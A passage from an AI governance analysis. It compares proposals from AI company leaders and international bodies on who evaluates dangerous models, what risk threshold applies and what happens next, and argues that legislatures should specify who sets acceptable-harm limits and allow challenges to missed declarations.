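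| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI and assessors it certifies | "Severe" risks | Recommend safeguards, with the developer deciding |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A Standards Body funded by AI companies | Models become too dangerous | Slow the whole industry |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Nobody named | Until safeguards are "sufficient" | Let developers pass a threshold |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government, with licensed testers | "Unacceptable" risk, or "significantly greater" capabilities | Block training or release, or impose a wait |
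| AI red lines | For governments to agree | A breach of an agreed line | For governments to agree |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody, since the panel only reports | No threshold | Inform governments |

The four company proposals differ over who should examine a model and what should happen afterwards. They are much vaguer about what result would count as a crossing. They use words such as "severe" and "unacceptable", so evaluators have to decide how much danger people should tolerate.

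A legislature could set a maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, or name an official who must publish one before the first ruling. Otherwise, whoever is evaluating a model when its developer is waiting to launch it will have to choose that limit.

A law could reasonably leave out exact test scores, since they go out of date quickly, but it should still specify who chooses them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing AI would mean in practice, and that policymakers will turn to flawed mechanisms later if no one develops workable ones now.

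Like the bills, OpenAI's June plan provides no way to challenge a missed declaration. If CAISI found nothing wrong with a dangerous model, an outside researcher who knew of the danger would have no right to make CAISI review the model again.
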